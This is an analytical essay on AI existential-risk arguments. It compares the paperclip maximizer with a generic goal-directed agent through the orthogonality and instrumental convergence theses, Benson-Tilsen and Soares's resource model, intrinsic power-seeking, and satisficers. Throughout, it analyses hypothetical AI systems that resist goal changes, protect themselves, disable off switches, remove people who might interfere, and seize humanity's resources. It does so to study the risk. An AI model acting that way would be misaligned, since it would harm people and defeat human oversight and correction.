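# How the paperclip maximizer differs from a generic goal-directed agent, and what follows for the argument about existential risk

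## The paperclip maximizer, the generic agent and the question between them

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. Writers on AI risk use it to show how a very capable machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone. It might kill people because they could interfere with paperclip production and because their bodies contain matter that could become paperclips. Many of these writers also use the example to represent the broader claim that agents with almost any goal would seek resources and power.

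The broader claim is about a generic goal-directed agent, meaning one that plans effectively towards a goal, whatever that goal is. The two agents are easy to conflate, but people may find the paperclip story convincing because of details that a generic agent lacks. If so, the story's conclusion that advanced AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future) might not apply to an AI whose goal nobody knows.

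### Where the example comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He mentions paperclips twice, for different purposes. The first time, he is warning against expecting artificial minds to share human motives. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supreme goal, with no wish to rebel. It could also be one "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom uses this passage only to establish that both minds are possible, and he describes no harm from either.

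Bostrom describes the catastrophe later, when he turns to the risks of development. In one sentence, he has a well-meaning team of programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine converts first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't explain the mistake or, at that point, why nobody stops the machine. Elsewhere in the paper, he supposes that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could kill, persuade or block anyone who interfered. He doesn't use the name "paperclip maximizer" anywhere in the paper.

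Bostrom also treats resistance to a change of goal as a feature of goal-directed agents in general, not just of the paperclip maximizer. An agent with top goal X judges its options by how well they serve X, and becoming an agent that wants Y would usually serve X badly. In 2003 he saw this as good news, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly.

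It is less clear who thought of the example. In the edit history of *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, one version credits Bostrom's 2003 paper. Another credits conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. A later version credits a March 2003 post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list. Since the post and the paper date from the same year, the example may well have no single inventor.

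The wiki definition is a good deal more exact than Bostrom's wording. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that other editors have also worked on, defines an expected paperclip maximizer as an agent that always takes whichever action it expects to result in the most paperclips. More precisely, the agent scores each possible future by multiplying paperclips by the seconds they last, over the lifetime of the universe. If $n$ paperclips ever exist and paperclip $i$ lasts $t_i$ seconds, the score is

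$$U = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n$$

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected $U$. The score is linear, so the millionth paperclip adds exactly as much as the first (if it lasts as long), and a thousand paperclips that last an hour are worth the same as one that lasts a thousand hours. An even chance of two million paperclips is worth the same as a certain million. At no point does the agent have enough.

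The entry adds that the agent may be a "bounded maximizer". The bound is on how much the agent can think through, not on how many paperclips it wants. Among the actions it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

So the definition makes three assumptions: the agent values a particular kind of physical object, no amount of that object is enough for it, and it always takes the highest-scoring option it has found. A generic goal-directed agent need not meet any of these.

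### The renaming, and two lessons from one story

LessWrong editors later renamed the idea the "squiggle maximizer". GreaterWrong's copy of the April 2023 version of the entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes an AI that maximizes the number of tiny paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. According to its historical note, paperclips were originally the example because nobody was likely to build such an AI and because paperclips have little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

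This choice backfired somewhat. Many people thought the story was about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and took its lesson to be that people can give an AI the wrong goal, which AI safety researchers call an outer alignment failure. According to the note, Yudkowsky has since said he meant to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes (in present-day systems, those that training produces) settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The note's history on the Alignment Forum shows that an earlier version stated the original lesson as fact, while a later one attributes it to Yudkowsky's subsequent statement. Bostrom's version, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, fits the wrong-goal lesson better, though he says too little about the mistake for us to be sure.

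Not everyone accepted the new name. In the discussion below the entry on GreaterWrong, one commenter argued that squiggles and paperclips are now different ideas despite their shared origin, and that literal paperclip maximization, as people usually understand it, isn't an example of squiggle maximization. Another agreed, saying that the paperclip story is a teaching aid that nobody takes as a forecast, whereas the squiggle maximizer looks like a theory of what an AI would really do in the end. This commenter had seen no argument for why squiggles are more likely than paperclips or anything else. That criticism of the entry seems right. The entry argues that human values are unlikely to emerge spontaneously from a generic optimization process, which is a reason to expect something other than human values, but not squiggles in particular.

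The comparison with a generic agent depends on which lesson one draws. If people give the AI the wrong goal, then somebody chose that goal, and one can at least ask what kind of goal people would choose. But if training produces a goal nobody chose, "paperclips" is a placeholder for whatever goal results. The argument then has to work for an agent whose goal is unknown, which is much closer to the generic agent.

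### Goals, means and the two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. People easily confuse the two, as an early exchange preserved in a mailing-list message from Yudkowsky (2004), headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, shows. The disputed claim was that a mind could do all the learning needed to turn everything in sight into paperclips while its goal stayed constant. Keith Henson, another poster, answered that a machine that started thinking about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and then reconsider whether to stick papers together at all. Henson's machine wants papers to stay together, and paperclips are its means. The paperclip maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake and values steel and electricity only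 as means of making them.

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that self-improving AI systems will tend towards maximizing the expected value of such a function. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, whatever its utility function is.

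Two theses connect these definitions to AI risk, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard wording of both. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a strange goal might still be irrational or immoral in some richer sense. He allows minor exceptions, since a very simple system can't hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely a given goal is or how hard it would be to instil, although Bostrom does think that simple goals like paperclips or digits of pi would be easier to build in than human values.

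Orthogonality alone predicts very little about what an agent will do, because it allows the agent to have any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to supply the missing predictions. In the first version of the thesis, *The Basic AI Drives* (published in conference proceedings the next year), Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include self-improvement, protecting the utility function from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. His running example in the talk is a chess-playing robot that resists unplugging, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. There he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and adds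 "I don't care what the goal is". He says only that resources would help with almost all goals, however. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes the slightly weaker claim that most goals require physical and computational resources.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, he points out, yet filing is useful to people with very different aims. He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that across a wide range of final goals and situations, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources. "Wide range" and "many" are imprecise, and much of the later argument is about how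 much they cover.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, tries to define the idea more precisely. It opens with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell what the structure is for, but can guess that its builders wanted to move matter and energy efficiently, because so many different purposes would call for that. The article then divides all possible strategies into those that include some behaviour X and those that don't. X is convergent if, for most goals that can be stated compactly, the best strategy includes X. As a rough test, X passes if it would be favoured by at least 90% of the short computer programs (between 20 and 1,000 bits) that could serve as workable utility functions. The article acknowledges that the 90% threshold is arbitrary, and nobody runs the programs, so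 the test relies on an intuitive judgement about what they would imply.

The article warns that showing X beats doing nothing isn't enough, because X also has to beat the alternatives. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but it isn't a good strategy when another seller charges $400.

### From a goal to a catastrophe

The argument for existential risk has five steps. An agent has a final goal that omits most of what people care about. It has a rule for choosing among actions, which in the standard version is the maximizer's rule. Applying that rule, it finds that more matter, energy, computing power and security would serve the goal, so it pursues them. It does so on a vast scale, because it can and because nothing in its goal or its rule gives it a reason to stop. Humanity then dies out or permanently loses control over its future (disempowerment), since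 people occupy resources that the agent could use and may try to stop it. According to a summary of the argument on Econlib (2016), leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips" to a paperclip maximizer.

The definition of the paperclip maximizer specifies its goal, paperclips, and its rule, to make as many as possible. Since every additional paperclip counts as much as the last, vast scale is hard to avoid for any such agent capable of it. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent has that ability or whether anyone can stop it. A generic agent is defined only as having some goal and planning well, so any further claim about it needs an argument.

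### Three things "just a maximizer" can mean

The paperclip maximizer is by definition one maximizer among many, with paperclips as its goal where another agent might have diamonds or chess victories. If calling it "just a maximizer with a more direct route" means only this, the claim has no consequences for risk and doesn't cover agents that have goals but aren't maximizers.

The remark could instead be about the word "direct". A paperclip maximizer can use resources directly, by turning matter into the thing it values. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi uses matter indirectly, needing it only for computers, power supplies and defences, and Omohundro's chess robot likewise wants money for chess books and tutors. On this reading, the paperclip goal leads to resource-seeking in fewer steps, which is probably part of why the example works so well on newcomers. That difference need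 not change what a capable agent would do, because a good planner will take an extra step if it helps achieve the goal.

The strongest claim is that replacing the paperclip maximizer with a generic agent changes nothing of substance. Several of the main authors write as if they believe something close to this. Bostrom switches freely between the goals of making paperclips, calculating pi and counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Omohundro makes his case with chess instead of paperclips. Arbital applies its argument about resources to a paperclip maximizer, a diamond maximizer, an agent that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and a benevolent superintelligence building a flourishing civilization, and concludes that all four would want more matter and energy.

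These substitutions are good evidence that paperclips as such don't matter, but much weaker evidence about an agent that wants a limited amount of something or doesn't maximize. Most of them change only the content of the goal. The agent still takes the best option it can find, whether the goal is to compute digits of pi without end, win as many games as possible or keep a button pressed for as long as possible. Counting sand is different, since Boracay has finitely many grains. To get unlimited resource acquisition from a goal like that, Bostrom needs a further argument, which he gives in a footnote about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Arbital makes an explicit exception for agents that avoid having a large impact and whose goals a bounded effort can satisfy, but holds that such agents are a minority among possible designs and that people would have to build them deliberately.

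The commenters on GreaterWrong, who don't claim that a generic agent would be safe, object instead that people use one label for both a simple story about a badly chosen goal and a prediction about where advanced AI ends up. They add that the story's vividness doesn't support the prediction. Arbital's article partly concedes this point, since it says that instrumental convergence describes the space of possible agents and doesn't predict what any particular research lab will build. Even someone who thinks a generic agent is as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer therefore needs a further premise about which possible agents people will build.

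## How each goal leads to seeking resources

Anyone who knows the paperclip maximizer's goal can work out in a few steps that it will want resources, without a theory of what agents in general want. For most other goals, reaching that conclusion takes more steps, and each extra step relies on a factual claim that could be false.

### Paperclips, a proof and a cup of coffee

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky speculated that an AI tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the earth to build supercomputers that could search through possible proofs more efficiently. The AI would need matter only to build computers, and it would need computers because a faster search is more likely to find a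 proof. This leads to consuming the earth only if the search is what holds the AI back, and if the benefit of extra computers outweighs the effort of building them. If a clever idea let the AI find the proof on one laptop, a planet-sized computer would be pointless. But if the conjecture has no proof, the AI might keep adding computers indefinitely, because it could never be sure that a bit more searching wouldn't succeed.

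The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a humbler example, a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, as Russell puts it, so it has a reason to survive even though nobody programmed it to want survival. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains reasons of this sort with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity: given an end that a system pursues over an extended period in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become necessary. An errand of ten minutes has few such conditions. The robot needs some charge in its battery, a clear path to the coffee machine, and nobody pressing its off switch before it gets back. The last of these is already awkward for its owner, but none of them gives the robot a use for a second battery, let alone a planet. (It might find a use for the planet if it would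 go to any length to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, but that depends on how it chooses among actions, not on coffee.)

Arbital gives a condition that separates these cases fairly well. A goal implies using every joule of energy if, for every plan $\pi_i$, there is a plan $\pi_j$ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_j] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i]$$

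The condition presumably covers only plans that leave some energy unused, since taken literally it fails for a plan that already uses all the energy there is. For the paperclip maximizer, it follows almost immediately from the agent's values, because another joule can help to make or preserve a little more paperclip. For the Riemann AI, it holds only while more computing improves the chance of a proof. It fails for the coffee robot as people ordinarily picture it, but could hold if the robot acted like Arbital's agent that keeps a button pressed, which spends the mass-energy of one more star to add another nine to its probability of success.

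### What changes when the route is shorter

An agent whose goal uses matter directly can economize only so far. If the smallest object that counts as a paperclip has mass $m$, an agent with total mass $M$ at its disposal can have at most $M/m$ paperclips at any one time. Better technology can reduce the waste in its factories, but it can't make a paperclip from less than $m$. The Riemann AI has no such minimum. If it finds a method that takes a billionth as many steps, it needs roughly a billionth of the computing, and it could also rent computers or ask a mathematician. Any way of getting the proof satisfies its goal, so it can switch to one that uses fewer resources.

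Agents that use resources indirectly don't necessarily take less overall. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, includes calculating digits of pi among its deliberately unrealistic examples of goals that would still let us predict some of what an AI would pursue. If an AI that wants as many digits as possible improves its algorithm, it gets more digits from each computer, but it can still use another computer. More efficient methods reduce an agent's demand for resources only if it wants a limited amount of the final product. The paperclip maximizer uses matter directly and also wants unlimited paperclips, and I think the lack of a limit is mostly what makes it dangerous.

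Because a paperclip maximizer can use matter directly for its goal, it also has less reason to keep people around. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* considers the suggestion that it should keep humans as trading partners, since even a less productive partner can be worth trading with. Humans could make paperclips for it, but it would get more by taking them apart and using the matter to build specialized paperclip producers. The article responds similarly to the suggestion that human life experience might be useful: the agent would get more from archiving every brain and simulating a much wider variety of minds.

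A paperclip maximizer clearly has an unfriendly plan available, because human bodies contain matter it could turn into paperclips. The Riemann AI would first have to compare what mathematicians contribute with what computers built from the same matter would contribute, though a sufficiently capable AI would probably favor the computers. Either plan also requires the AI to be able to take people's resources without losing much in the attempt. By contrast, taking the office apart would not help the coffee robot with its task.

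The paperclip maximizer's goal gives it only indirect reasons to pursue the other standard instrumental goals. Its own hardware isn't a paperclip, so it wants to survive only because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain, it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. It protects its goal for the same kind of reason. Self-improvement requires further knowledge. According to Arbital, a system won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that would achieve more with it. The Riemann AI could reason the same way about its proof.

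None of these agents values survival unconditionally, either. Arbital compares them to a chess program, which usually protects its pawns but gives one up if that leads to checkmate. A paperclip maximizer would accept its own destruction if a successor better at making paperclips were ready to take over.

In the familiar story, the paperclip maximizer kills people to use their atoms as raw material and to stop them from interfering. Only an agent whose goal is a physical object would want the atoms, but almost any agent that has not yet achieved its goal has a reason to stop people from interfering.

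### Why an indifferent agent still takes resources

Frank Tipler, a physicist, has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to examine claims like this one. It divides the universe into $n$ regions, and at each moment region $i$ is in some state $s_i$. The agent holds a set of resources and distributes them among the regions. In each region it then chooses an action, and the resources it has put there determine which actions are open to it. The action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. "Resource" is a broad term here that can include technology or the means of travelling to another region. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of a separate score for each region's final state:

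$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

The agent follows whichever feasible sequence of actions gives the highest total.

Suppose that people live in region $h$ and that the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so $U_h$ is constant. Suppose also that the agent can do something in $h$ that yields more resources than it uses, such as building solar panels that collect more energy than it took to make them. Let $u$ be the highest total utility the agent can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from $h$. If the resources gained from $h$ would allow a plan worth more than $u$ in those other regions, then every plan that takes nothing from $h$ is worse than that one, so every optimal plan takes something from $h$. The agent's indifference doesn't protect the region, because disturbing it doesn't reduce $U_h$.

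An agent that cares slightly about the region $h$ may still take resources from it. Suppose the best total score the agent can get elsewhere is 100 without resources from $h$ and 150 with them. The agent will take something from $h$ if its best and worst possible scores for $h$ differ by less than 50.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants 1s, and it may care about some regions more than others. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in $h$ and like it as it is, at 0101. The other region is 0000, and the agent cares only about the 1s there. If it leaves $h$ alone, it has to burn two of the bits in the other region to flip the remaining two, so it ends up with two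 1s. If it burns everything in $h$, it can flip all four bits in the other region.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't fit this case because it values paperclips equally in every region, including $h$. An agent that values 1s equally in both regions is a closer analogue. Its best plan is to burn three of the six 0s and flip the other three, which leaves five 1s. Both of the 0s that people wanted in $h$ are gone, but the two 1s survive. The paperclip-like agent fills the region with what it values and burns some of the rest, while the indifferent agent burns all of it. People don't get what they wanted in either case, but the indifferent agent does more damage.

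The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests, because it shows only that the agent takes something from $h$, and a bucket of seawater would count. In the Bit Universe the agent strips $h$ completely because energy is scarce and every bit is worth burning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the earth is also well worth stripping, since a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and the biomass on it holds on the order of a hundred million more. They reply to Tipler that richer resources elsewhere don't protect the earth, because an agent can take both. Anyone who expects the agent to leave the earth alone has to think that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. This is a good reply if the agent always has a use for more resources.

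Several assumptions drive the result:

- Extra resources must allow a strictly better outcome. If the coffee robot can already get a perfect score without touching $h$, then some optimal plans may take from $h$ while others leave it alone, and the model doesn't settle which the robot follows.
- Having more resources never makes the agent worse off, so it never has a reason to turn them down for their own sake.
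- The agent finds the best plan there is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this requires something close to omniscience, and that their model can't show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way.
- Only final states count. The agent gives no weight to how it reached them, for example whether it broke a promise on the way.
- Taking resources must pay for itself even after whatever people do to resist. The agent trades with people for as long as trade yields more than force, which the paper considers a reasonable expectation only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

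The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in the basic model can destroy it. One can add a rule that the agent loses its powers if certain regions enter certain states, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such fixes somewhat ad hoc. The model therefore supports the claim that agents seek resources much better than the claim that they try to survive.

For the generic agent, this proof improves on a list of examples because it covers any goal that meets its conditions. But while a paperclip maximizer can obviously use more matter, since paperclips are made of it, the proof has to assume that resources from $h$ would improve the outcome elsewhere. Later theorems about randomly drawn goals try to address how many goals satisfy that assumption.

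### Wanting power for its own sake

An agent could also want resources or power as a final goal. The paperclip maximizer does not have such a goal. According to Arbital, a separate desire for resources could even make it worse at making paperclips, since it might hoard resources instead of using them.

In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alex Turner (2024) suggests that training might produce AI systems that want power for its own sake. People train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve acquiring money, computing power or some kind of access. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led the system to acquire them. Those processes may come to favour gaining power in general, even when the task doesn't call for it. Such a system might reserve more computing power than an experiment needs, just in case, or skim a little of the money it makes for its user. It needn't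 have any long-term plan, and it could even care about people.

Turner's earlier paper with Smith and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), treated power as a means and proved theorems about how optimal agents tend to behave. The 2024 argument is about habits that training leaves behind, so it doesn't require an optimal agent or a final goal that the power would serve.

One commenter on the post saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that an agent facing many kinds of tasks should keep savings and spare computing power, much as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong, and that it must at some point stop deliberating and act. The commenter gave the example of muscles, which "intrinsically desire" to fire when told to but still serve the whole body's purposes. Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase,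 that the processes he has in mind make the whole system seek power for its own sake, not as part of a larger plan.

The distinction seems real to me in principle, though the commenter is right that it would often be invisible.

If extra power clearly wouldn't help with the task, an agent that wants power only as a means has no reason to take it, but an agent that wants power for its own sake still does. The two would behave alike during training, where gaining power usually does help. Humans are a precedent for wanting something useful for its own sake. Arbital points out that natural selection gave people curiosity, a separate drive to learn things whether or not they turn out to be useful, while a paperclip maximizer would calculate how much a fact is worth for making paperclips.

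An AI that wants power for its own sake seeks resources as directly as the paperclip maximizer does, even if nobody gives it a strange goal. In his post, Turner hypothesizes that training might produce this desire, but he doesn't present it as a finding. If he is right, the argument from a generic agent's goals leaves out a danger, because a system with a modest task like fetching coffee could want power anyway.

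### Whether instrumental goals are friendlier

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that each instrumental goal comes with an implicit constraint not to ruin the agent's other instrumental goals, and that a final goal ("terminal" in their paper) has no such constraint. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. A baker who goes out to buy cocoa powder has to avoid smashing the eggs or melting the oven on the way, because the cake still needs both. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts.

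The example then moves to a restaurant, where several chefs want the business to succeed and the cake is only a means to that end. Nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow, but clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any dish. By the usual reasoning about instrumental convergence, a chef would seize as many of these resources as possible. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, the chef keeps them available for everyone and puts the eggs back where the others will find them. They claim that the chef needs no "special sauce" to behave this way.

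That last claim is doubtful. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent that wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. Once the agent switches to tea, the coffee-seeking subprocess should stop. But according to the post, anything that works as an agent will by default keep pursuing its target, so the larger system needs a way to manage it. Turner's hypothesis describes what might happen when that management fails.

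Even if an agent pursues every subgoal with restraint, that restraint protects only its own project. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post considered a paperclip maximizer that builds factories. It has to avoid damaging its overall ability to make paperclips, so it will look after its mines and power lines, but this gives it no reason to look after people once they stop being useful. The same applies to agents with other final goals. The Riemann AI would take care of its data centres and could still demolish a hospital to make room for another data centre. Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit, saying that their chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The same commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal, and that the idea of instrumental goals adds little to the explanation.

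Wentworth and Lorell's more ambitious suggestion is to drop the final goal. Their AI would avoid interfering with whatever is useful for a wide range of goals, no matter whose, and they hope it would therefore let people understand and correct it. This is a different design from the generic goal-directed agent, which by definition has a final goal, so the proposal gives no reason to think that the generic agent is safe. The commenter first predicted that such an AI would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only if this typically left other agents' plans intact, and that it would make what it built available to them. The commenter then liked the idea more, but still guessed that an AI that really obeyed such constraints couldn't do much.

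Other commenters doubted that the constraints would protect the right things. In war or law enforcement, one side's plan is to defeat the other's, so an AI can't avoid obstructing someone. People also care about many things that aren't useful for most other goals, which the constraints might not protect. One commenter compared this to a chef who keeps the plates clean and the counters clear, which does little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

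## How much an agent wants and how it chooses

Whether the coffee robot would ever have a use for a planet depends on the shape of its utility function and its rule for choosing, which people tend to conflate when they use the word "maximizer". The shape of the utility function determines how much each extra unit of resources is worth to the robot. Its rule for choosing could be to take the best plan it can find, settle for any plan that is good enough, or pick at random from the better ones. The paperclip maximizer has a utility function that never stops rising and takes the best plan it can find, but an agent can have either feature without the other.

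### Linear, diminishing and fixed goals

If a paperclip weighs one gram and the maximizer's factories waste no steel, each kilogram of steel adds a thousand paperclips, so the agent's utility is linear in steel as well as in paperclips.

Now give the Riemann AI $R$ units of computing, and suppose that its chance of finding a proof is

$$P(R) = 1 - e^{-R}$$

The first unit adds 0.63 to that chance. The third adds 0.09 and the tenth only 0.00008, by which point the AI is more than 99.99% likely to succeed. Most people would say it has all the computing it needs. If it always takes the best plan, though, it also wants the eleventh unit, which adds 0.00003, and even the hundredth. Its utility can never exceed 1, but that doesn't limit the resources it wants.

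In the simplest version of the coffee example, the robot needs exactly one unit of battery charge. More charge adds nothing, so even a strict maximizer has no reason to get a second unit, though it also has no reason to refuse one. This holds only if the robot is certain that one unit is enough. If the battery might leak, a second unit slightly raises its chance of success, and its situation starts to resemble the Riemann AI's.

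A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. The proof and the coffee are satiable goals, but paperclips aren't. If a goal is only almost satisfied, a maximizer will pursue whatever small gain remains unless the pursuit carries a penalty. Suppose the Riemann AI loses 0.001 in utility for each unit of computing it uses. The seventh unit adds about 0.0016 and the eighth only about 0.0006, so the AI stops at seven. A fixed penalty per unit doesn't make the paperclip maximizer stop partway. If the penalty for using a kilogram of steel is equivalent to one paperclip, the maximizer gains 999 from every kilogram and keeps going indefinitely. If the penalty is more than a thousand paperclips, it uses no steel at all.

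### Bostrom's million paperclips

In chapter 8 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a limited goal would prevent what he calls infrastructure profusion. A wiki entry, EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, defines this as an AI turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. Someone might expect an AI that wants a million paperclips to build one factory, make them and stop. Bostrom thinks that it might well carry on, and he tries several versions of the goal:

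- If the AI wants at least a million paperclips, it can keep making more in case it has somehow fallen short, since a surplus does no harm.
- If it wants exactly a million, a surplus would spoil the result. It can still count the paperclips again, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to think about what it might have overlooked.
- If it wants between 999,000 and 1,001,000, a small miscount no longer matters, but it can't be completely certain that the total is in that range.

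All three versions fail because a reasonable agent never gives exactly zero probability to having missed its goal, since its sensors could be faulty or its memories false. The same reasoning is behind his earlier footnote about 32 paperclips.

Suppose the AI gets utility 1 if it has met its goal and 0 if it hasn't, and it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted and fallen short. Stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999999. If another full check, with any needed repairs, would halve that chance, checking would raise the expected utility by 0.0000005, to 0.9999995. A maximizer that loses no utility by checking will make this check, and then another for half that gain. No number of checks brings the chance of failure to zero, so stopping is never the best plan.

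The result changes if effort slightly reduces utility. If each check reduces utility by 0.00000001, the AI makes six more checks and stops, because the seventh would add less utility than it takes away. If each check reduces utility by 0.000001, the AI makes no more checks.

Bostrom's argument also needs some available action that reduces, on balance, the agent's remaining doubt about success, and conquest may not do that. An agent that is already 99.9999% sure of success would be foolish to start a war that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing, if losing meant that people melted down its paperclips. The remaining doubt gives the agent a reason to recount its paperclips, but it is a reason to take over the world only if the agent can do so at almost no risk to what it already has.

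A penalty on effort has weaknesses as a safeguard. Somebody has to define effort, and if the definition covers only the AI's own electricity and running time, the AI can have other machines do the counting without penalty. The penalty also discourages only actions with tiny gains. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the AI off before it has made its million paperclips, disabling the switch raises its expected utility by about 0.01, which is a million times the 0.00000001 penalty for a check. So the AI would stop once it had nearly finished, but it could still have a strong reason to remove people who might interfere before then.

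*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, includes a suggested research project on how to ask for ten paperclips without asking for a universe devoted to slightly improving the odds that ten have been made.

### Settling for good enough

Another approach keeps the goal and changes the rule for choosing. A satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts an option that meets some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Bostrom imagines an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. This AI won't recount the paperclips to remove a one-in-a-million doubt. But the first plan it finds might be to do whatever makes success most probable, using the whole galaxy if necessary. That plan also passes, because the threshold limits only how unreliable a plan can be, not how extreme.

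Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. His example is an agent whose utility is linear in paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Being 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips is enough to meet that target. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well in expectation, because it always makes the choice with the highest expected utility. So whenever the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the strategy. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, Armstrong thinks the rewriting is the easier option. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as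 maximizers, unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this trick.

The argument shows only that a satisficer would find it acceptable to become a maximizer, which is weaker than the title's claim. Bending wire into ten paperclips is also acceptable, and surely simpler than rewriting one's own decision procedure. The danger is more serious for difficult goals, where any direct strategy is long and building a maximizer may be a shortcut. These are also the goals for which people are most likely to want a very capable AI.

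In one case, a satisficer does have to change. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* imagines Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only

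$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) = 8.5$$

which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9, so she rewrites herself. Another commenter replied that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance would simply plan to refuse the first offer, with no rewriting. That agent would behave like a maximizer on the game show, but where several strategies passed the threshold it could still settle for any of them.

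Much of the discussion below the post was about what "content with 9 paperclips" means. Suppose an agent is offered a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips. The gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so an agent that applies the limit to the expected number, as Armstrong's does, meets its target by taking the gamble and can stop there, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent that applies the limit to the actual number gives no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. It values the gamble at $9 \times 10^{-100}$ and would much rather make nine paperclips. As Armstrong says, this second agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It has no interest in astronomical payoffs, but it will recount its nine paperclips, as Bostrom's AI does.

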